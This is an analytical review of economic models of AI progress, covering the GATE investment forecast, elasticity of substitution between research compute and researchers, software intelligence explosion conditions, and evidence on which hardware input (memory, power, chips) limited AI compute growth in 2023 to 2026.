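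The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year in total, and full automation would let AI do all of their work. Spending an extra $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by a year could easily be worth it.

Yet under the default formula, spending all $25 trillion on chips would add compute equal to about 5.4 times the existing stock, compared with 1.3 times for $200 billion. The planner would be spending 125 times as much to add only about four times as much compute. Some of the $25 trillion would actually go to research, where the default exponent also gives low returns to extra money.

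Epoch AI's newsletter on lead times called the $25 trillion prediction dubious. Potlogea and Ho were unsure what explained the gap between the model's prediction and actual investment. They suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, that automating physical work might be expensive, or that investors might see flaws in the model that its builders had missed. They still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development might do.

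The model's investment result is weak evidence because the same default settings predict that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The planner invests heavily because it expects such rapid growth, so an error in the growth forecast carries over to the investment. The planner can also direct the whole world's output without having to convince lenders to fund its investments.

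Epoch AI built optional additions to make the model more cautious. One reduces the effect of research spending, to represent benefits that go to competitors and the public instead of the company that pays. It hardly changes investment in 2025, perhaps because research spending already has little effect in the model. Research spending has an exponent of 0.14, so dividing the budget by ten lowers the growth it produces by only 28 percent.

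### Adding uncertainty

Uncertainty about how far automation can go has a larger effect. In the basic model, the planner knows that AI will eventually do every task. With the uncertainty add-on, the planner assigns a probability to each of several possible limits, and cannot rule any of them out until AI either passes the lowest one or gets stuck there.

In one of Epoch AI's examples, investors start with a 50 percent chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it can do at most 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it can do them all. Once AI can do more than half, they rule out the lowest limit. The paper's formula uses the standard rule for updating probabilities, which gives 60 percent to the middle limit and 40 percent to full automation. Epoch AI's documentation instead splits the lowest limit's 50 percent equally between the other two, which gives 55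 and 45. When AI passes 80 percent, investors become certain of full automation.

The planner therefore spends less at the start, when much of the investment might be wasted, and has reason to spend more each time AI passes a possible limit. This is closer to how actual investors behave.

Potlogea and Ho tested the add-on together with the reduced effect of research spending. They assumed a 50 percent chance that AI could automate at most 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it could automate all of them. Initial AI investment in the model fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. That is still around $16 trillion a year, about forty times the roughly $400 billion that the largest technology companies spent on all capital investment in 2025. Even when they also prevented workers from moving to other tasks, the model economy was growing by 12 percent a year by the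 time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

The add-on leaves out the possibility that worries actual investors most, that AI will fall short of their hopes and leave them with too many chips. In every simulation, the highest limit that the planner considers turns out to be the true one, so news about AI's abilities is never worse than expected. Investors in the model may still regret having spent too little on chips.

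## How compute and researchers combine to produce better algorithms

*GATE* measures research in dollars, so it cannot distinguish a developer that gains researchers from one that gains chips. The difference matters more now that AI models do some of the research, because extra AI researchers still need compute for their experiments. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, worked with seven other economists on simple models of this feedback to find out whether AI capabilities will start to improve faster.

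### Three production functions

In the production functions below, the output is research effort, F, and the inputs are research compute, K, and research labour, L, each set to 1 at the start.

With fixed proportions, each researcher needs a certain amount of compute and has no use for more:

**F = min(K, L).**

The Cobb-Douglas function, named after two economists of the 1920s, lets each input partly replace the other:

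**F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).**

The exponent γ is compute's output elasticity. If γ is 0.5, one percent more compute raises research effort by half a percent.

The third function has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which can take any value from zero upwards:

**F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).**

The CES production function includes fixed proportions (σ = 0) and Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) as special cases. Suppose the number of researchers grows tenfold, compute stays the same and γ is 0.5. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so research effort becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times the original.

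| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | × 3.2 | × 32 |
| 2 | × 4.3 | × 266 |

For a tenfold increase, the choice between 0.5 and 2 changes the answer by a factor of 2.4. For a thousandfold increase, which is possible if the researchers are AI models, it changes the answer by a factor of more than 130. When σ is below 1, research effort can never pass a ceiling, however many researchers there are:

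**ceiling = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)).**

Research effort then improves algorithms, the methods that developers use to train and run models. Most studies use an equation like the one in *GATE*, with F in place of dollars:

**growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × F^λ.**

A is software efficiency, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. A ratio of 2 means that software efficiency eventually doubles twice each time research effort doubles.

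In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked what would happen if AI could fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion occurs if this loop keeps speeding up without new hardware, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour.

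| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas become easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β |
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |

Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then make ever faster progress. In their model, an explosion is therefore realistic only if σ is at least 1.

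### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI developers responded when compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost chooses its inputs so that

**ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).**

If σ is zero, the company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher whatever the prices. If σ is above 1 and one input becomes cheaper relative to the other, the company buys so much more of that input that its share of the budget rises.

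The data cover 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages come from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute.

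Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that accounts for how a fixed amount of compute may become less useful to researchers as models grow. An experiment that was close to full scale in 2018 would be tiny by 2024. They replaced research compute with the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the developer's own training runs. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are needed in fixed proportions.

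The two versions disagree because they price compute differently. Developers spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, so by that measure developers appeared to be switching to the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, developers were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as they would if the two were complements.

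Whitfill and Wu reported similar results when they changed the sample or the data. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage figures, they estimated 2.30 and almost exactly zero. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They called this qualitatively similar, although their model makes an explosion implausible when the estimate is below 1.

The first estimate also changes if better software makes experiments cheaper, because the effective price of compute has then fallen further than chip rents suggest. If software efficiency grew as fast as the ratio of wages to the price of compute, the same data would give a σ of about 1.8 instead of 2.58. This kind of correction moves the estimate towards 1 but cannot take it below 1.

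A more basic problem is that the method assumes developers can buy as much compute as they want at the market price. When chips are scarce, compute per researcher partly reflects how many chips a company could get.

### Is research compute always a third of training compute?

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this ratio on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024.

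The result of the version based on experiments depends mostly on this assumption. The number of full-scale experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption makes it constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation. The estimate then depends on comparing staff numbers with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

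The estimate of 2.58 is less fragile, but it would also be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. For example, if research compute fell tenfold relative to training compute while wages rose a hundredfold relative to the price of compute, the estimate would be 0.5 too high.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and training, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. That is about nine dollars of other research for every dollar of final training, or about 27 times the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu used.

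Both sets of figures can be right if OpenAI's accounts count test runs and unreleased models as training. But Whitfill and Wu applied the accounting ratio to a list of published models that leaves out most of those runs, so they probably underestimated OpenAI's research compute in 2024 by a wide margin.

An error of the same size every year would not affect either estimate, because the regressions allow each company its own constant. Epoch AI's breakdown covers a single year, so it contradicts the level of the ratio but not the claim that the ratio was stable. Better evidence against stability comes from 2025, when OpenAI's research budget grew but GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If the ratio moved as much in earlier years, the −0.10 estimate has little value as a measurement. The idea behind it, that researchers need larger experiments as models grow, could still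 be correct.

### How much weight compute deserves

Other studies assume σ is 1 and estimate compute's output elasticity. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put it at 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for labour. They found that pay made up about 80 percent of the value added by the American research and development industry, and in a competitive market with a Cobb-Douglas function, each input's share of income equals its output elasticity.

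The result is consistent with five decades of data, in which computing resources doubled roughly every two years and the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute, a two-year doubling in computing resources produces a ten-year doubling in output. Compute growth therefore leaves little for growth in the number of researchers to explain, even though the model gives researchers four times the weight of compute.

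Douglas and Verstyuk also use a very broad measure of compute. They count American investment in computers of all kinds and assume that AI research always used the same fraction of it. Yet Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of that investment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Performance on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers or patents did, and they suggest that faster growth in AI compute may be part of the reason.

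Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same rule to AI developers' spending. They estimated that 59 to 75 percent of research spending goes to compute, and used 0.67 as compute's output elasticity. This estimate is more relevant to the leading developers than the pay share of an industry that includes laboratories with few computers.

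Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who works on the Gemini models and guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This implies a similar output elasticity of ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.7.

| Basis | Compute's output elasticity | Effect of 10 times the compute | Effect of 10 times the researchers |
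|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.2 | × 1.6 | × 6.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | × 4.7 | × 2.1 |
| Gemini researcher's remark | 0.7 | × 5.0 | × 2.0 |

The figures in the last column hold only if σ is 1, which can't be inferred from the remark. Ten times the compute would also give a fivefold gain if σ were 0.5 and γ were 0.89, but ten times the researchers would then raise research effort by only 11 percent. The same gain from compute is possible with σ = 2 and γ = 0.57, in which case ten times the researchers would raise research effort 3.7-fold. So even if the guess about compute is accurate, it can't be used to estimate how much AI researchers would help.

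Ho and Whitfill used their 0.67 to estimate the returns to research. At OpenAI, compute spending grew by 1.3 log points a year (3.7-fold) and staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold), while software efficiency grew by about 1.1 (threefold). The returns to research are therefore

**1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.**

That is just below the threshold for an explosion, even if compute were no obstacle. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the returns fall to a third of that, about 0.32. Estimates that measure research by counting papers give higher returns, with a central value of 1.89 for language models, but a third of that is still below the threshold of 1.

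### If compute alone improves algorithms

Some forecasters leave researchers out altogether. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how a slowdown in compute would affect the time horizon of AI models. It assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on research compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

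In the forecast, the horizon depends on training compute and software efficiency:

**growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency).**

Growth here means growth in log points. Software efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research compute. So if training and research compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth halves the horizon's growth.

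Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training compute at roughly the same slope in both families, with an e of about 0.45, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. With that e and returns to research of 0.95, compute growing fourfold a year would double the horizon about every seven months, the rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

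Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that can do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and models would reach 50 percent reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

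The projected slowdown had not begun by late 2026, so this forecast is still untested. But recent progress is already hard to explain with compute alone. On METR's updated set of tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. To match that pace with the same e and returns to research, compute would have had to grow almost ninefold a year, more than twice as fast as OpenAI's did.

Including human researchers in the model makes little difference to the forecast. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added them with a Cobb-Douglas function and found that halving compute growth would reduce the horizon's growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them. However, they mistakenly gave labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. Swapping the weights to correct this makes the reduction about 47 percent.

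AI systems that do research could make a larger difference, because their number can grow much faster. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 60-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to keep the horizon growing at the old rate. No company could hire people that fast, but Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew even faster during 2026, at least when valued at list prices.

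### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Most of these models treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to several worse ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that no number of first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding researcher. His model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

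Both are necessary for an explosion. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot learn new tasks, the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort cannot exceed

**(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))**

times what the human researchers could do alone. In this model σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from *GATE*. The ceiling is then about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do nine tenths. At 26 percent, the share of research work that Anthropic estimated Claude led in August 2026, it would be only 2.2.

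If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips provides the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, which has the effect of population growth.

Tadepalli estimated the returns to research for efficiency and for capability. An explosion requires both to exceed 1. His estimates were 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges he chose.

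Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. It is also poorly measured, with estimates from his four sources ranging from a 1.1-fold to a 3.2-fold gain per year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The capability estimate relies on time horizons. Tadepalli calculated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. He based this on how working hours are distributed across METR's tasks, but only 15 of the tasks he used take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. The projects that matter most for full automation may last for months, and the data don't show how much research time they take up.

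The model also leaves out experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges; he describes his work as a theory of AI labour, not of every use of compute. The omission could change the result. If research compute counts as an input, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, inputs have grown by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. If that compute then stays fixed while AI labour grows, the returns fall by a further two-thirds under a Cobb-Douglas function, to 0.27.

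Another omission works in the opposite direction. An AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as an efficiency gain. Tadepalli notes that such superhuman judgement is prominent in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress.

### The dispute over a compute ceiling

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model influenced *GATE*, argued in detail against a low ceiling in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper was published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Davidson was responding to an argument by Epoch AI, which had cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing. If σ were also 0.7 in AI research and γ were 0.5, unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold.

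Davidson doubted that studies of manufacturing are a good guide to AI research. They usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase research labour a millionfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cited, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

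Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson thought that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work within days or weeks.

He also found the ceilings too low to believe. With abundant AI labour, a developer could design every experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all of its code. After talking to AI researchers, he considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. He therefore estimated that σ is between about 0.83 and 1.

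That inference depends on γ, which Davidson set at 0.5 and treated as less important. The table shows the results if γ is instead two thirds, which is close to compute's share of research spending.

| σ | Ceiling if γ = 1/2 | Ceiling if γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| 0.67 | × 4 | × 2.3 |
| 0.83 | × 32 | × 7.6 |
| 0.91 | × 1,024 | × 58 |

At a σ of 0.83, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and readers who agree would have to assume a higher σ. Those who trust the estimates of σ more than intuitions about speed would conclude that compute is a tighter limit than he thought.

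Some historical evidence supports his view. In the same formula, a shortage of researchers also limits what compute can do. Compute per researcher has grown enormously since 2014, so if σ were as low as 0.5, extra compute should be nearly worthless by now, but developers are paying a premium for it.

This argument is much weaker if the scarce input is full-scale experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way. Davidson replied that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments, and that better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. He also pointed out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of full-scale experiments the world can run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, but progress in algorithms has not slowed.

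The world's total may be the wrong thing to count, since a few developers do much of the important work. According to Epoch AI's figures, the compute that OpenAI did not use for final training runs in 2024 could have run 900 experiments, each using one percent as much compute as all of those final runs together. The leading developers may never have faced the shortage that Davidson describes. If they haven't, their steady progress is not evidence that they could manage with fewer experiments.

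Davidson concluded that compute would probably not stop an explosion early on but could well do so later. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware. But within his own range for σ, compute could matter fairly early. If γ is 0.5 and research labour increases a thousandfold, progress would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

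AI researchers use compute that could otherwise run experiments. A developer with enough compute can still gain by running some, although Inference Magazine argued that it should run none unless their ideas are better than those of its best people, because experiments, not researchers, limit AI developers. Suppose γ is two thirds, σ is 1 and a developer can use its research compute either for experiments or for AI researchers. It should begin to run AI researchers once that compute, if used entirely for them, could do more than twice the work of its human staff. If it could do ten times their work, the best choice is to give AI researchers 27 percent of the compute, and research effort rises by 25 percent. If it could do a hundred times their work, research effort rises about 2.5-fold, which is still far less than the growth in labour.

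Time sets a separate limit, which the standard equation leaves out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists fixed compute and the months needed to train each new model as obstacles, but argues that both could plausibly be worked around. Ho and Whitfill noted that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

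Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data will add little, so they propose experiments. A developer could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. It could also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a handful of companies can afford to do this at full scale. Those companies could now also run the compute-budget experiment with AI systems as the researchers, varying the number of systems and their compute separately. This would measure σ far more directly than 27 firm-years of spending data.

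## How to tell which resource is binding

The cleanest way to find out which input limits output is to vary one and hold the others fixed. Nobody can do this to the whole AI industry, so analysts infer the binding resource from prices, idle equipment, queues and companies' own statements, any of which can be misleading.

### A shortage in numbers

Suppose the industry has enough chips for 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, enough power for 10 and enough memory for 9. Each gigawatt needs all three, so

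**capacity = min(12, 10, 9) = 9 gigawatts.**

Enough memory for one more gigawatt would raise capacity to 10 gigawatts, so memory's shadow price is one gigawatt of capacity per gigawatt's worth of memory. Extra chips or extra power would add nothing, so their shadow prices are zero. Companies still pay the ordinary price for the power they use, but they have no reason to pay a premium for more.

If a gigawatt of working capacity earned $12 billion a year, a company that had already paid for the chips and power but lacked the memory would pay up to $12 billion a year, less running costs, for that memory.

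Adding memory alone raises capacity only until it reaches 10 gigawatts, where power becomes a limit too. A company that bought enough memory for three more gigawatts would gain only one. Getting from 10 to 12 gigawatts takes both more memory and more power, and going beyond 12 takes more chips as well. A forecaster therefore has to know how far away the next limit is as well as which one applies today.

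A calculator from a Stanford University course applies the same minimum rule to growth rates. By default, chip production grows by 45 percent a year, networking by 35, memory bandwidth by 28 and energy capacity by 15, so energy comes out as the limit. The course notes call the calculator a "pedagogical toy", and comparing growth rates is a mistake if some inputs start with more to spare. For example, if there were enough power for 10 gigawatts of computing but only enough memory for 9, and both grew at those rates, memory would remain the limit for about a year before power became the limit.

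### When one input can replace another

The minimum rule assumes fixed proportions. The CES function from the previous section, with equal weights on the three inputs, allows them to partly replace one another. The last three columns give the capacity gained per extra gigawatt's worth of each input, for small additions.

| σ | Capacity (GW) | Memory | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
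| 0.1 | 9.7 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

At a σ of 0.1, memory is still clearly the scarcest input. At 0.5, extra memory adds only about a quarter more than extra power, so it makes little sense to call either the bottleneck.

Engineers do find ways to use less of a scarce resource by using more of another. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in the KV cache, which takes up a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache. According to Sevilla, the compression makes one part of the calculation three to four times as long but greatly reduces the data that the chip has to read from memory. SemiAnalysis describes how operators can also move part of the cache to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. That reduces demand for HBM but increases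 demand for DRAM and solid-state drives, which were also scarce in 2026.

### High prices

Buyers bid up the price of a scarce input, so a price far above production cost is a sign of shortage. Server DRAM prices nearly quadrupled in 2026, much too fast for production costs to explain.

A seller with few rivals can charge high prices even without a shortage. In 2025, components made up only about a quarter of the price of AI chips, even though power was reportedly the tighter limit. Not all of the rest was profit. Prices can also stay low during a shortage if buyers have long contracts, as with HBM4 memory in 2026.

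Changes in open-market prices are therefore more informative than the size of the margin. Rents for old chips are especially useful, because they should fall every year as better chips arrive. If performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the rent for an H100 should fall by about a third each year, so even a flat rent is evidence of growing scarcity.

### Idle equipment

Equipment that sits idle while its owner waits for something else is better evidence, since more of it would add nothing. In a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that chip supply was no longer his problem. Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. Nadella was talking about both electricity and how fast Microsoft could finish buildings near a power supply, though news reports treated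 the problem as a shortage of electricity.

Companies leave some capacity idle on purpose. In Epoch AI's one-gigawatt example, the servers cost about $425 million a month and the building, network and other capital about $210 million, so it makes sense to finish the building before the servers arrive. An empty hall is therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage. A warehouse full of chips is stronger evidence of a shortage of power or buildings, because no company would plan to leave such expensive equipment unused. But chips normally spend weeks or months between delivery and use, and a single company's stock may reflect its own bad planning. Another company might have had power ready for Microsoft's chips.

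### Queues and backlogs

A long queue shows that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at the current price, but not how much more, because buyers exaggerate. Forss (2026) argued in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that over-ordering makes announced demand a poor guide to lasting investment.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month, its customers need 120, and it divides its output in proportion to their orders. A customer that orders the 12 units it needs gets 10. Next month it orders 14.4, hoping to get 12. If every customer does the same, total orders rise to 144 and this customer still gets 10. A manufacturer that expanded to meet those orders would make 24 more units a month than its customers need.

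Economists call this growth of orders along a supply chain the bullwhip effect, and *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) applies the idea to AI hardware. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that today's memory shortage will lead to overcapacity.

Cancellations help show whether a queue reflects real demand. When Chinese cloud companies cut their memory orders in late 2026, North American companies quickly took the DRAM, so at least some of the demand in the queue was real. There has been no comparable test of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for grid connections worldwide.

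### The response to more of one input

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips is close to an ideal test of whether memory is the binding limit. They have the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 when running Llama 70B, a language model from Meta.

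If the supply of HBM is fixed, the memory in 100 H100s would be enough for about 57 H200s, which could produce as much output as 108 H100s. The industry would then get about the same output from 43 fewer processors. This assumes that an H200 produces 1.9 times as much as an H100, which is a best case for one model, and training might respond quite differently.

Total spending is a much weaker test. Companies buy all the inputs at once, the results arrive a year or two later, and better chips would have raised output anyway. If a budget grows by half but buys only 8 percent more hardware, as TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implied, something must be scarce, but identifying it requires the prices of the separate inputs.

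### Statements by interested companies

Managers know more than outsiders about their own companies' shortages, but they also have reasons to slant their accounts of them. *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a "golden age" of AI and declared that "compute is revenue" after the company's data-centre revenue rose 117 percent in a year. Nvidia sells compute, so Huang has a commercial interest in that claim. The revenue figure is firmer evidence than the slogan, although it reflects prices as well as quantities sold.

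A cloud company with disappointing sales would rather blame limited capacity than weak demand. Nadella's remark implied strong demand, but he also had to admit that expensive chips were sitting idle. Statements in securities filings, such as Anthropic's warning about the cost of short-term compute, deserve more weight because investors can sue over false ones.

### A large cost is not a shortage

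An input that makes up a small share of cost can still have a high shadow price, which is what buyers would gain from having more of it. In the opening example, memory could cost $1 billion per gigawatt and chips $20 billion, and capacity would still stop at 9 gigawatts for lack of memory. Electricity is only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a large data centre, but the servers can't run without it. Servers are the largest cost, but Microsoft had more of them than it could use.

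Economists sometimes infer an input's importance from its share of spending, as Douglas and Verstyuk did for research. This method works only if buyers can get as much of every input as they want at the market price, which they can't do in a shortage.

A resource's rising share of cost can be a sign of shortage if its price is free to rise, as with memory in 2026, but the share can also fall during a shortage. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* named advanced packaging and HBM as the two steps holding back chip production. Over the next two years, packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent of the component cost of AI chips, yet in June 2026 eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* still listed it among the growing bottlenecks.

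### The shortages of 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the price of renting an H100 at short notice passed $9 an hour, according to Tunguz. The processors were scarce because packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were in short supply. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and HBM makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. There was plenty of capacity to make the silicon itself. Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5 percent of what TSMC could make with the relevant production process.

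Rents then fell, and Denain and Wu later assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Improvements in chips at the average rate would have brought a $9 rent down only to about $4 in two years, so chips had probably also become easier to get. The comparison is rough because short-notice rents are higher than contract rents.

By most accounts, power was the next limit. Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026) describes data-centre power as the main constraint in 2024 and 2025. Nadella's account of idle chips at Microsoft supports this for at least one very large buyer. Power shortages slowed construction, but AI data-centre capacity still more than tripled in eighteen months.

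In 2026 the shortage moved back to chips, this time including the silicon itself. Huxiu reported in May that TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines were running above their planned capacity and that customers had booked all of its 2-nanometre capacity until 2028. Demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. TSMC and other leading manufacturers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. The shortage was also pushing up chip rental prices. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the bottleneck moves around the supply chain and had returned to chips.

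Memory was the best-supported candidate for the binding constraint within the chip supply chain. Its price rose fastest, its makers could not meet demand, and each gigabyte of HBM took three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The evidence from idle equipment is less clear. In the second quarter, American cloud companies had DRAM they could not use until more server CPUs arrived, so extra DRAM was of no use to them for a few months.

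Tunguz gives a different order, with memory and flash scarce in 2024 and 2025, server CPUs in late 2025, hard disks in 2026, and finally data centres, at $20 billion per gigawatt. He dates shortages by component prices, which can rise well before a component stops anyone from building, whereas Huxiu's chronology is about what limited the expansion of computing capacity. Both describe averages, but in 2026 a British developer could be waiting for a grid connection while a Chinese cloud company with ample power was waiting for AI processors.

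### Epoch AI's 2024 ranking of the limits

The 2024 study estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow, to test whether the compute used in the largest runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That growth would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
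| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no comparable quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because many of the steps must run one after another, and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the developer owns.

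Epoch AI concluded that power would probably bind first and chips second. This ranking compares only central estimates, because the ranges overlap heavily. The logarithmic midpoint of the range for power across several sites is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the median for chips is 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

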